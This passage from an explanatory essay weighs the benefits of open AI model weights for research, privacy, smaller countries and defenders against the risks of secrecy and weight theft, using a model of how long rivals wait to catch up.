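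Safety researchers also need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and UK AISI says some of its own research of this kind depends on open models. It adds that users can run an open model on private machines without sending their data to anyone, and that the developer can't change the model or take it away.

Shared access matters most to people with little money or bargaining power. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Other institutions can study that release to learn how to make a model as well as how to use one.

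Open weights help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. UK AISI worries most that a developer can't undo a release if a dangerous use comes to light later.

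Some of the benefits don't require publishing weights or methods. Toner wants companies to disclose the results of safety tests, what they train their models to do, how they decide whether their precautions are sufficient, and how far AI is automating their research. Little of this would help a competitor build a model. Companies could give the most sensitive parts only to the government, or to an auditor working on their premises under a confidentiality agreement. This would improve scrutiny, but it wouldn't give a university a model to experiment on or give a small country a model of its own.

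### Whether secrecy rewards thieves

The remaining argument is that secrecy mainly rewards the dishonest, because companies that respect the law lose access to an advance while those willing to steal it can still get it. This argument is most convincing when the thief is a powerful state, since RAND judged in 2024 that no AI company could yet protect its weights from such a state's top-priority operations.

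In the model of competing routes, secrecy increases the advantage of stealing. When the method is public, a rival willing to steal waits 4.8 months on average and an honest rival waits 5.5. When the method is secret, the average waits are 12 and 18 months, so the advantage grows from less than a month to six months.

But the thief also waits 7.2 months longer. Whether the leader should accept that trade depends on whom it wants to delay. If it fears one well-equipped foreign rival, secrecy without good security may mostly delay companies other than that rival. But secrecy stops nearly all criminals who could download a published file but couldn't break into the leader's servers, so it makes more sense if they are the main worry.

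Stolen know-how is also harder to use than published know-how, because the thief has to limit who sees it, as the leaders of the Soviet bomb project did. A company that trains its engineers with a rival's stolen notes risks exposing the theft, since any of those engineers could later take a job with the rival.
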